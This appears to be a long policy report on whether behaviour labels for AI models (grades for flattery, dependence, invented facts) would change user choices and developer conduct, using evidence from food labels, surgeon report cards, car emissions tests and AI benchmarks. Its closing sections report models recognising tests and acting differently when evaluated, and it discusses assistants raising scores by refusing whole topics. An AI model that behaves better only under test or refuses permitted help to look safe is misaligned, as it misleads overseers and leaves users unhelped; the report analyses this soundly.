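In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with an agreeable style, from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only subscribers got the model back.

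*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. In 402 of them (27%), users expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Other users had spent months fitting their work around its quirks and objected to losing it without notice.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this figure understates the model's appeal because most users no longer had access to it. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers at the time, according to 9to5Mac. If the 0.1% refers to all weekly users, it represents about 900,000 people, a number equal to nearly 2% of subscribers.

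These users noticed without a label that their assistant's behavior had changed, and some wanted the more agreeable version back. But the posts came from people who cared enough to protest losing something they already had, so these posts don't show how many new users would choose GPT-4o if they could see its grade for flattery.

ChatGPT now lets users pick a friendlier style and adjust its warmth. The same model could receive different grades for flattery at different settings, so a label would have to state which settings the testers used.

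### Switching over the Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes calls on social media to delete ChatGPT. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower:

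| US figures | Change |
|---|---|
| Uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February compared with the day before | +295% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store, same comparison | +775% |
| Downloads of Claude, same comparison | +51% |
| Daily users of ChatGPT, compared with the previous week | −2% |

ChatGPT uninstalls roughly quadrupled, but this is weak evidence that many people left, because Lee doesn't say how many uninstalls there were and they may be rare on an ordinary day. The number of people using ChatGPT each day barely fell, and by mid-March the app was again first in Apple's US store, ahead of Claude.

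Still, a rival can grow a lot by attracting a small share of the market leader's users. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude's audience would have doubled if one in 60 ChatGPT users had moved to it. A label that persuaded 2% of people to switch could therefore matter a great deal to a small developer with good grades on it.

It isn't clear how much of Claude's growth came from the dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presented the surge in downloads as consumers' verdict on the two companies, while Apptopia attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and advertising. Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February, before the dispute peaked. Its share of daily US users rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February, and OpenAI announced its deal only on the last day of February. The dispute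 probably did help Claude climb from the twenties to first place, which takes far more downloads than climbing from 124th to the twenties.

People were reacting to a company's conduct, not to a label or to how its assistant treats them. The story was national news and involved strong political loyalties, and users had an obvious alternative. Some of those leaving also cited a donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting President Trump. The reaction did not depend on a close comparison of the two companies' terms, since Axios reports that the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had also recently given Claude a way to import another assistant's memory of its user, which made moving easier.

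A C for flattery on a label would attract much less attention, though it would still be there after the news coverage ended. The episode shows that some people will switch quickly when they care about the reason and know which assistant to switch to, but it doesn't show how many would switch because of a grade.

### Do people prefer flattering assistants?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The team also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

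People who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who got the disapproving one. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, this willingness was 21% and 28% lower.

Yet people liked the flattering chatbot better. In the live conversations, they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. These are differences in average ratings, so the second figure doesn't mean that 13% more people would return.

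The study also compared flattery with harsh criticism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title shows that the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may prefer flattery to a scolding without preferring it to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

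In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said that its advice was the most objective.

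This preference may have a downside that people can't see in a short trial. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The difference is small, and the people with the flattering chatbot didn't spend less time with others.

Two further studies suggest that people's preference for flattery has limits. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two flattering versions and one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. About 400 people either debated policies with one of the four or got its feedback on emails they had written. The accuracy-first version came last for respect and satisfaction, but the flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one.

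In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants found an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weak.

| Study | Assistants compared | Subject | Preference |
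|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering, disapproving | Personal conflicts | Flattering |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Flattering, neutral, challenging | Personal situations | Flattering, by a small majority |
| Naveed and Fain | Flattering, ordinary, accuracy-first | Policy debates, emails | Flattering or ordinary, about equally |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-flattering, ordinary | Economic decisions | Ordinary |

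The results fit together if people like roughly the amount of agreement that assistants already give them, and would dislike less but don't want much more. The ratings that developers use to train models suggest the same. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), people favour somewhat more validating answers on average, but ties are common, and the preference is often strongest where agreement is justified.

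That is a problem for a label, because ordinary assistants already agree with users a lot. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, Naveed and Fain's ordinary assistant was accurate 59.6% of the time and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. A user who switched to an assistant labeled as less flattering might therefore enjoy the conversations less.

Ordinary flattery is more harmful in some settings than in others, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot favoured arguments for whatever people were already inclined to do, yet talking with it moved their decisions 0.22 standard deviations away from that initial leaning, probably because it also gave them useful information. A grade for flattery would be more helpful if it covered personal advice separately, since the evidence of harm is strongest there.

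### Would "agrees with you" be a warning?

A person looking for an honest opinion on a business plan might take a label reading "Often agrees with you" as a warning, but someone who had just argued with a friend might take it as a recommendation.

A warning about flattery might affect whether people keep using a chatbot. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a label could correct a mistaken belief. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. In the warning-label experiment, a notice about flattery made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

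However, GPT-4o's defenders fought to keep it after months of publicity about its flattery. In the three-chatbot experiment, most people chose the flattering one because they felt understood, and a low accuracy score wouldn't address that reason. For these users, flattery may be part of the appeal, like the sugar in sweets, which Chilean shoppers kept buying despite the warnings.

Some of the 45% who chose the neutral or challenging chatbot would also use the label. They already wanted something other than flattery but had to talk with all three chatbots to find it, and a grade would let them find it sooner.

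A label that reported failures would be harder to mistake for praise. Birch's 69%, for example, could be restated as "Gave in to a mistaken user in 31% of tests." A label could also rate warmth separately, so that people wouldn't think they had to give up a friendly assistant to get an honest one. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's judgement about equally whether the chatbot sounded warm or machine-like, which suggests that developers could remove the flattery and keep the warmth.

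It may be difficult to make an accuracy-first assistant seem respectful. Naveed and Fain told theirs to remain respectful, and people still rated it as less respectful than the others. Some users may experience disagreement itself as rude. Designers could test several label wordings on randomly chosen groups and check whether each one led people towards flattering assistants or away from them.

### Buyers who choose for other people

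Someone who chooses an assistant for others doesn't get the pleasure of being flattered by it. A head teacher has little reason to want software that tells pupils their weak essays are excellent, and so would see a poor grade for flattery as a clear defect. Parents are in a similar position, but they have no more time to compare grades than other consumers and can't control what their children use elsewhere.

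Schools, employers and public bodies can also pay somebody to read the detailed results, write a minimum pass rate into a contract, and ask for tests of the actual product instead of the underlying model. Each of their decisions also covers many people. Under the chain model's assumptions, a label leads 18 of every 1,000 individual users to switch, whereas a school that changes supplier moves every pupil's school account. Employers have also produced their own ratings, as the purchasing cooperative in Wisconsin did for hospitals.

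The argument about these buyers relies more on such reasoning than on records of their purchases. One of Cao and colleagues' interviewees did say they would compare the privacy of tools for legal work if the information were available. Another said his institute had banned some AI tools, so employers sometimes restrict the choice.

People may keep using their existing assistant even when an approved one is available. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 526 students and employees at a German university with its own chatbot. Of these, 116 regularly used both that chatbot and ChatGPT. These 116 trusted the university's chatbot more, thought it more private and noticed fewer invented facts in its answers.

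The belief about privacy had some basis, since the university kept chats out of model training. But most of its changes were to the chatbot's appearance, such as adding the university's logo and colours. Showing the notice about possible mistakes only on the login page may also have made users less watchful. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that people may treat an institution's approval as a sign of quality, much as the interviewees treated popularity. A school that misread a label could therefore lead more people to use a poor assistant and to think well of it.

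Institutional buyers may also want different things than the people who will use the assistant. An employer might care a lot about invented facts and very little about emotional dependence. The Pentagon looked closely at what Claude would and wouldn't do, and wanted fewer safeguards.

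## How producers respond to being scored

A behaviour label could help people who never look at it, if developers change their assistants to get better grades. Producers in other markets have often responded to published scores, in some cases more than their customers did. Some improved their products, while others raised their scores without doing so.

### Recipes just under the limit

Chile's black octagon warning depends on a sharp cut-off, so a small change to a recipe can remove it. In 2016, 55 breakfast cereals exceeded the limit of 350 kcal per 100 g. By 2018, 13 of them no longer did, and eight of those were right at the limit. Of 27 cereals above the sugar limit of 22.5 g, nine dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 g. Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a cut-off "bunching". It is good evidence that manufacturers were trying to avoid the label,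 because a general trend towards healthier food would not stop at the limit.

Barahona and colleagues calculate that these changes cut the average sugar content of cereals by 11.5% and the average calorie content by 2.8%. In their model, shoppers' choices alone cut sugar from cereal by 6.8% and calories by 0.6%. The first pair of figures describes the products on sale and the second describes what people bought, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that manufacturers did more than shoppers to reduce calories.

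The response varied widely between foods. Barahona and colleagues found that manufacturers reformulated nearly all yogurts above the sugar limit to fall below it, but only about 5% of cookies. A cheap sweetener can replace the sugar in yogurt without changing the taste much, but sugar also gives cookies bulk, and they may crumble without it. Manufacturers were also less likely to reformulate in categories where products were far above the limit. Some sugary soft drinks stayed the same, probably because their makers already sold a sugar-free version.

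Chile tightened its limits in 2018 and 2019, on a schedule announced at the start. By 2021, producers had reformulated most liquid products again, and these clustered at the stricter limit. Among solid foods, yogurts accounted for much of the second round of changes. The stricter limits therefore led to further improvement mainly in products that were cheap to reformulate.

The reformulated food did contain less sugar. Barahona and colleagues found little sign that manufacturers had cut one nutrient while increasing another that was still below its limit. The octagons don't cover sweeteners, however. Of 17 reformulated cereals with known ingredients, 47% had started to use maltitol, 35% stevia and 29% sucralose. Whether the new recipes are healthier overall depends partly on the effects of those sweeteners.

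### What the new recipes were worth

The cereal study also estimates the benefit to consumers in dollars, counting health, price and taste:

| What can change after the labels appear | Gain per person per year |
|---|---|
| Shoppers' choices only | $0.27 |
| Choices and prices | $0.25 |
| Choices, prices and recipes | $0.46 |

The full gain equals 1.8% of what people spend on cereal. Manufacturers' responses made it 70% larger than shoppers' choices alone would have. By this measure, shoppers still contributed more than manufacturers, because healthier recipes cost more to make and manufacturers passed some of that cost on to customers. For a reformulated cereal, the extra production cost was about 4.4% of the average price. The model assumes that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones, so the true gain is smaller if they taste worse.

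Reformulation made the labels somewhat less informative. Once producers had reduced the sugar in sugary cereals to just under the limit, the average cereal without a warning contained more sugar than before, so picking any unlabelled box became a less healthy choice.

The best cut-off also depends on whether producers respond. In a simplified, sugar-only version of the model, a limit of 16.5 g per 100 g would benefit shoppers most if recipes never changed. If manufacturers can reformulate, the best limit is 8.5 g, and consumers gain 20% more than they would under the 16.5 g limit. Designers of a behaviour label who chose the cut-off that best separated today's assistants could likewise make it too lenient to get the most improvement from developers.

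### Dishes added and dropped

A calorie count has no cut-off, so a restaurant gets no sudden reward for making a recipe slightly lighter. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared 31,045 entries from the online menus of 78 large chains in England before and after the labelling law.

| Average calories per item | September 2021 | September 2022 |
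|---|---|---|
| All items | 445 kcal | 436 kcal |
| Items on the menu in both years | 437 kcal | 439 kcal |
| Items dropped after 2021 | 458 kcal | |
| Items added by 2022 | | 434 kcal |

The overall fall was 9 kcal, or 2% (interval 1 to 16 kcal). It came from replacing higher-calorie dishes with lower-calorie ones, as dishes that stayed on the menu did not change significantly. The percentage fall is about the same as the 1.8% that the Cochrane review found for customers' choices.

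The average combines large increases and decreases. Burgers lost 103 kcal and sandwiches gained 88. Calories per item fell in pubs but rose by 42 kcal in Western fast-food chains. Menus change every year anyway, and there was no comparison group, so the law may not have caused the overall fall. These figures exclude chains whose calorie counts were online only in 2022, which the researchers included in a supplementary analysis.

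More importantly, the study gave every menu item equal weight because the researchers had no sales figures. A chain that adds salads nobody orders will lower its average without changing what people eat. An AI company could similarly improve its average grade by adding a well-graded model while most customers keep using the default.

Most earlier evidence comes from the United States, and it also suggests that restaurants added new dishes more than they changed existing recipes. Essman and colleagues cite a US study suggesting that the national mandate may have encouraged large chains to introduce lower-calorie items. Another US study of local laws found no change in average calories, though restaurants with labels offered a larger share of healthier items. A pooled analysis of 45 studies estimated a reduction of 15 kcal per item under mandatory labelling.

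Calorie labels could affect what people eat by changing menus, even when customers ignore the numbers. Luick, Bandy and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the English calorie labelling policy on the energy content*, followed 142 British workplace cafeterias that introduced calorie counts in April 2022. Customers did not immediately buy lower-calorie items. But the average item on offer lost 1.8 kcal when the menu changed in April and 4.2 kcal when it changed in July, and the average item bought lost 3.8 kcal in July. This pattern is consistent with the supplier changing the menu first and customers eating what was there, but also with menus being lighter in summer. Because the study had no unlabelled cafeterias for comparison, Luick and colleagues could not attribute the change to the labels.

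### Surgeons and their sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The two states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were, because otherwise the surgeons who took the hardest cases would have looked the worst.

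The risk adjustment could account only for what was in the records. Two patients may both have diabetes on file, but a surgeon who examines them can see that one is much frailer. The surgeon gets a better score by declining that patient, without operating any better. Even a fair adjustment leaves surgeons a reason to avoid risky patients, because a few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a public list. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. In the same survey, 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill people.

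Dranove and colleagues studied all elderly Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. They included patients who never had surgery because death rates among bypass patients fall whether surgeons improve or turn the sickest people away. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The researchers measured how ill patients had been by their hospital use in the previous year, then compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere.

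| Group in New York and Pennsylvania | Change relative to other states |
|---|---|
| Bypass patients | 4–5% less ill before surgery |
| All heart-attack patients | No fall in prior illness |
| Healthier heart-attack patients | More bypass operations, slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure |
| Sicker heart-attack patients | No clear increase in bypass operations, about 2 percentage points more readmissions for heart failure |

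The sicker patients' usual readmission rate for heart failure was 9.4%, so an increase of two percentage points is substantial. The evidence on deaths was mixed. Hospital spending rose for both groups, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards did patients more harm than good.

As their supporters had hoped, the cards made severely ill heart-attack patients more likely to be in teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. The data end in 1994, too early to show whether gradual improvements in surgery later outweighed the harm. So it may be true both that New York's worst hospitals improved, as Bevan and Hamblin report, and that some surgeons protected their scores by choosing their patients.

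An assistant could avoid hard cases even more easily than a surgeon can, by refusing to answer. If a label counted only harmful replies about self-harm, an assistant could get a perfect score by ending every such conversation, which would leave the people who most need a good reply without one. ImpactBench reduces this risk by also scoring desirable behaviours, but a reader who looks only at the rows for avoiding harm would not see that the assistant had failed to help.

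### Cars built for the test

European carmakers had a financial incentive to score well on carbon emissions. In 2007 the EU announced limits on the average emissions of new cars, which it phased in from 2012, and many countries began to base car taxes on the same official figures. Those figures came from a laboratory test in which a driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers.

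*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how carmakers could exploit loose testing rules. They could remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors, overinflate the tyres, and tune the engine to run especially well at the speeds used in the test. The carmakers paid the testing firms, which therefore had little incentive to be strict.

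Reynaert and Sallee calculated cars' real fuel consumption from fuel-card records, which showed the fuel purchases and mileage of about 266,000 drivers of company cars in the Netherlands. Cars launched around 1998 used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test, and those launched in 2014 used almost 55% more. About 65% of the improvement in test results since the rules arrived did not occur on the road.

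Some gap between official and real-world fuel use is normal, since people drive faster and use air conditioning. But the gap grew sharply at every major carmaker just as the figures began to matter, which points to gaming. It persisted when the researchers allowed for fuel type, car model, distance driven and the date of each fill-up. They could not rule out that company-car drivers differ from others, but that would explain the growth only if the difference had grown too.

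The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found a similar pattern using reports from drivers on a fuel-tracking website. These figures, from ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024), are for combustion-engine and hybrid cars in the EU:

| CO2 per kilometre | 2009 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 146 g | 118 g | −19.5% |
| On the road | 172 g | 162 g | −5.8% |

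The official figure fell by 28 g and the real one by 10 g, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement was missing here too.

Gaming distorted the official ratings more than it distorted comparisons between new cars. Reynaert and Sallee found that the gap between official and real-world figures varied no more between models in later years than in earlier ones. A buyer comparing two cars launched in 2014 could still learn something from the official ratings, even though both cars' ratings were far too optimistic. The ratings would have badly misled someone comparing a new car with an old one.

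Buyers may even have gained from the deception. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, honest compliance made cars less attractive or more expensive, and buyers gained more from avoiding this than they lost from wrong information, though the environment was worse off. That result depends on a binding rule that is expensive to obey. Without one, gaming leads buyers to overvalue the product and pay too much. A voluntary behaviour label would be closer to this second case, so its users could not expect a similar benefit to offset the harm from wrong information.

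The carmakers in the fuel study mostly took advantage of vague rules, but Volkswagen broke the law. Its diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the US limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by using portable equipment to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults, but admitted the deception in September 2015 after US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

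In each case, investigators found the problem by using data that the producer could not easily arrange in advance. They looked at patients whom surgeons had not chosen, fuel bought on ordinary journeys, and exhaust measured outside the laboratory.

Europe has since made such data routine and introduced a more realistic laboratory test. According to the European Commission, new cars have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and national authorities must test cars already in use. The gap has shrunk, but official fuel economy under the new test was still too high for cars registered in 2022, by 23.7% for petrol models and 18.1% for diesels, according to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*.

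Plug-in hybrids are a special problem because their official figures depend on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity. The EU corrected the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. But newmobility.news (2026) reports that the ICCT's Peter Mock says the figures are still inaccurate. It also reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, so a label's owner can face pressure not to fix a score even when it knows how.

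### The cheapest way to raise a score

These cases fit a simple account in which a producer compares the value of a better score with the cheapest way to get it. Yogurt makers improved their product because doing so was cheap. Cookie makers mostly accepted the warning, because new recipes were difficult and any laboratory can measure sugar. Carmakers needed large improvements and faced a test with loose rules, so much of their measured improvement was not real.

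Suppose a label puts a warning on any assistant that scores below 60% on dependence. The invented assistant Alder scores 55%, and avoiding the warning is worth $6 million to its developer. The developer can retrain Alder to behave better, or it can teach Alder phrases that impress the judge and change little else. Each further point is harder to gain than the last, so assume that costs rise with the square of the improvement, the same shape that Barahona and colleagues used for cereal recipes:

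- a real improvement of *x* points costs $0.3 million × *x*²
- a false improvement of *y* points costs $0.1 million × *y*²

Alder's real points, *x*, and false points, *y*, must add up to 5. The developer spends least when the next small gain costs the same whether it is real or false, so 0.6*x* = 0.2*y*. The solution is 1.25 real points and 3.75 false ones, at a cost of $1.9 million. This removes the warning, but three-quarters of the improvement is false.

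Now suppose random audits, with penalties, make gaming nine times as expensive. The table shows the result, along with two other cases.

| Case | Lowest cost of reaching 60% | Developer's choice | Real gain | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder at 55%, gaming cheap | $1.9 million | Reaches 60% | 1.25 points | 3.75 points |
| Alder at 55%, with audits | $5.6 million | Reaches 60% | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
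| Alder at 55%, gaming impossible | $7.5 million | Accepts the warning | 0 | 0 |
| Another assistant at 45%, gaming cheap | $16.9 million | Accepts the warning | 0 | 0 |

Audits triple the real improvement. But if gaming becomes impossible, honest improvement alone costs the developer more than the warning does, so the developer stops trying to avoid the warning. The label is then accurate, but the assistant is no better. To improve the assistant as well, the label's owner would have to make the warning more costly to the developer, for example by placing it where more people see it, or make real improvement cheaper by publishing methods that work. The developer of the assistant at 45% is too far from the cut-off to try at all, like the maker of a very sugary cookie.

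If a published pass rate has no cut-off and every point is worth $1.2 million, each developer keeps improving until the next point costs that much. With the same costs as before, a developer gains two real points whether its assistant starts at 55% or 45%. It also gains six false points when gaming is cheap, but only 0.7 with audits, which do not reduce the real gain. Barahona and colleagues make a related point about sugar taxes, which reward every gram removed and so give even the makers of very sugary products a reason to cut sugar. However, readers may ignore small differences in pass rates, which would make each point worth very little.

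### Which behaviours are cheap to fix?

No developer seems to have published what it would cost to improve each behaviour on a label, so this table is a judgement based on how assistants work and what their users like.

| Behaviour | Cheap change that might raise the score | Real improvement | Risk of losing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Hedge every answer or decline more questions | Train the model to check sources and recognise what it doesn't know | Low, since users also want correct answers |
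| Unsafe advice | Add a stock disclaimer or refuse whole topics | Tell risky requests from ordinary ones and answer each properly | Low to moderate |
| Flattery | Open with an objection, then give way | Retrain on feedback that rewards accuracy over agreement | Moderate, since some users prefer agreement |
| Encouragement of dependence | Add a line about seeing friends | Stop claims of affection and attempts to prolong the chat | High, since the behaviour itself keeps people talking |
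| Doing students' work | Ask for the student's ideas first, then write the essay | Keep helping the student to write it | High, if other assistants still write essays |

Invented facts are the closest match to yogurt. Reducing them pleases users as well as improving the developer's grade, so the developer has reason to do it even without a label. Dependence is closer to the cookie, because the feature that earns the bad score may also help sell the product. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot, so a developer might fear losing users by making it less flattering.

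That fear may be exaggerated. Naveed and Fain's participants liked an extra-flattering assistant no better than an ordinary one, so developers could probably remove the most obvious flattery without making their assistants much less popular. A company that sells workplace subscriptions may also care less about long personal chats than one that sells advertising. The same label could therefore lead one company to improve its assistant and another to add only a stock disclaimer.

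The form of the test also affects how hard it is to raise a score with surface changes. A disclaimer can improve a single reply, but it helps less in longer conversations like the one in which Claude Sonnet 5 ended up writing the student's essay. A developer would have to make the better behaviour last at least as long as the test.

### Has a rating changed an assistant?

Meta is the nearest documented case of a producer changing after being scored, but there is no proof that the rating caused the change. Common Sense Media rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk to teenagers, the worst level on its scale. It reported in its full assessment that help for teenagers in crisis was unreliable and sometimes did not appear even when they explicitly described self-harm.

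In late August 2025, Meta announced that it was retraining its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, or have romantic conversations with them, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). The chatbots would direct teenagers to professional help instead. Meta also restricted which chatbot characters teenagers could use.

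The rating was only one source of pressure. The A.V. Club's *Meta chatbots will now avoid bringing up topics like suicide and self-harm* links the change to a Reuters investigation earlier that month, which revealed that Meta had permitted "sensual" chats with minors. The Decoder also mentions political pressure. Meta might well have acted without the rating. It called the changes interim.

A company can quickly remove a chatbot's worst replies by making it refuse a topic, much as surgeons improved their figures by declining frail patients. But Common Sense Media had also criticised Meta AI for rejecting teenagers who sought help in a healthy way. A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm could repeat that fault unless it handles the referral well.

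In October 2025, Meta addressed some of its critics' objections by announcing controls that would let parents block some or all of its AI characters. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not be able to turn off the main assistant, although Common Sense Media had judged Meta AI unsafe for teenagers both as an assistant and as a companion.

A coarse rating can hide progress. In 2025, OpenAI added parental controls and special handling of sensitive topics for teenagers to ChatGPT. Common Sense Media (2025) called the new safety features meaningful progress but still rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers that October. A parent who saw only the rating would not have known that anything had improved, and a developer in that position gets little public credit until it improves enough to change its rating.

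Unlike the hospital and car studies, neither case combines the same measure before and after with an independent check on whether people were better off. The AI Nutrition Label could provide the before-and-after measure if its owners test each new model on the same metrics. It has been public only since October 2026, which is too recent to show how developers will respond.

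## Which behaviour measures would survive gaming

A ranking of chatbots by public vote and a test of how well models repair software are two of the best-known scores older than the AI Nutrition Label. Both became less informative as developers competed on them, for reasons that would also apply to a behaviour label.

### The best of 27 attempts

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compare two anonymous replies to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score that works like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models there and were free to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

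Each test score depends partly on luck, so the highest of 27 scores is probably too high. Suppose the developer of Birch, an invented assistant, could submit 27 identical copies for the flattery test, each tested on 200 new conversations. If the true pass rate is 69%, the best copy would score about 75.5% on average. The label would then show an improvement of more than six points even though the assistant hadn't changed.

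Singh and colleagues tried this on the real ranking with two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the company behind the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said the advantage fades as new people vote. It also argued that every developer is allowed to test several versions, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

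The reply makes a fair point that a lead of 11 points is small. On the usual scale for such ratings, it means winning about 51.6% of votes instead of half. But the overlapping intervals don't answer the criticism, because choosing the luckiest result raises a score even when all the differences are noise. A difference of 11 points can also change a model's rank where four models are within 17 points of each other. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers had entered their own models in the ranking.

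The two sides also disagree about training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard, unlike the ranking, has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about the ranking. But ImpactBench also has fixed tests and an AI judge, so the result is a useful warning for behaviour labels.

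A developer can also enter a version of its model in the ranking that differs from the one it releases to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the ranking's operators as saying that the version of Llama 4 Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then had to add the publicly released version separately.

Arena's rules are now stricter. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several private versions, but a score earned before release stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after release. A developer that offers a model early must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it isn't. The owner of a behaviour label could adopt both rules cheaply by rerunning every top-scoring version on fresh conversations before publishing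 a grade.

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs, for instance because they required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

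That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the test could measure little further improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes. OpenAI then probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Google's model did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number.

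This could happen without anyone cheating, because the tasks came from public code, which many developers use for training. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now tags its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

ImpactBench is exposed in the same way because MIT Media Lab publishes the test situations, the full conversations and the judge's verdicts. Future models could learn from them even if no developer intends it.

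### When a model suspects a test

A model can behave differently in a test even if it has never seen that test before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found in pre-release testing that recent models often suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one test.

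If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test score will overstate how well it behaves in everyday use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a model may learn to recognise tests without its developers intending it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months.

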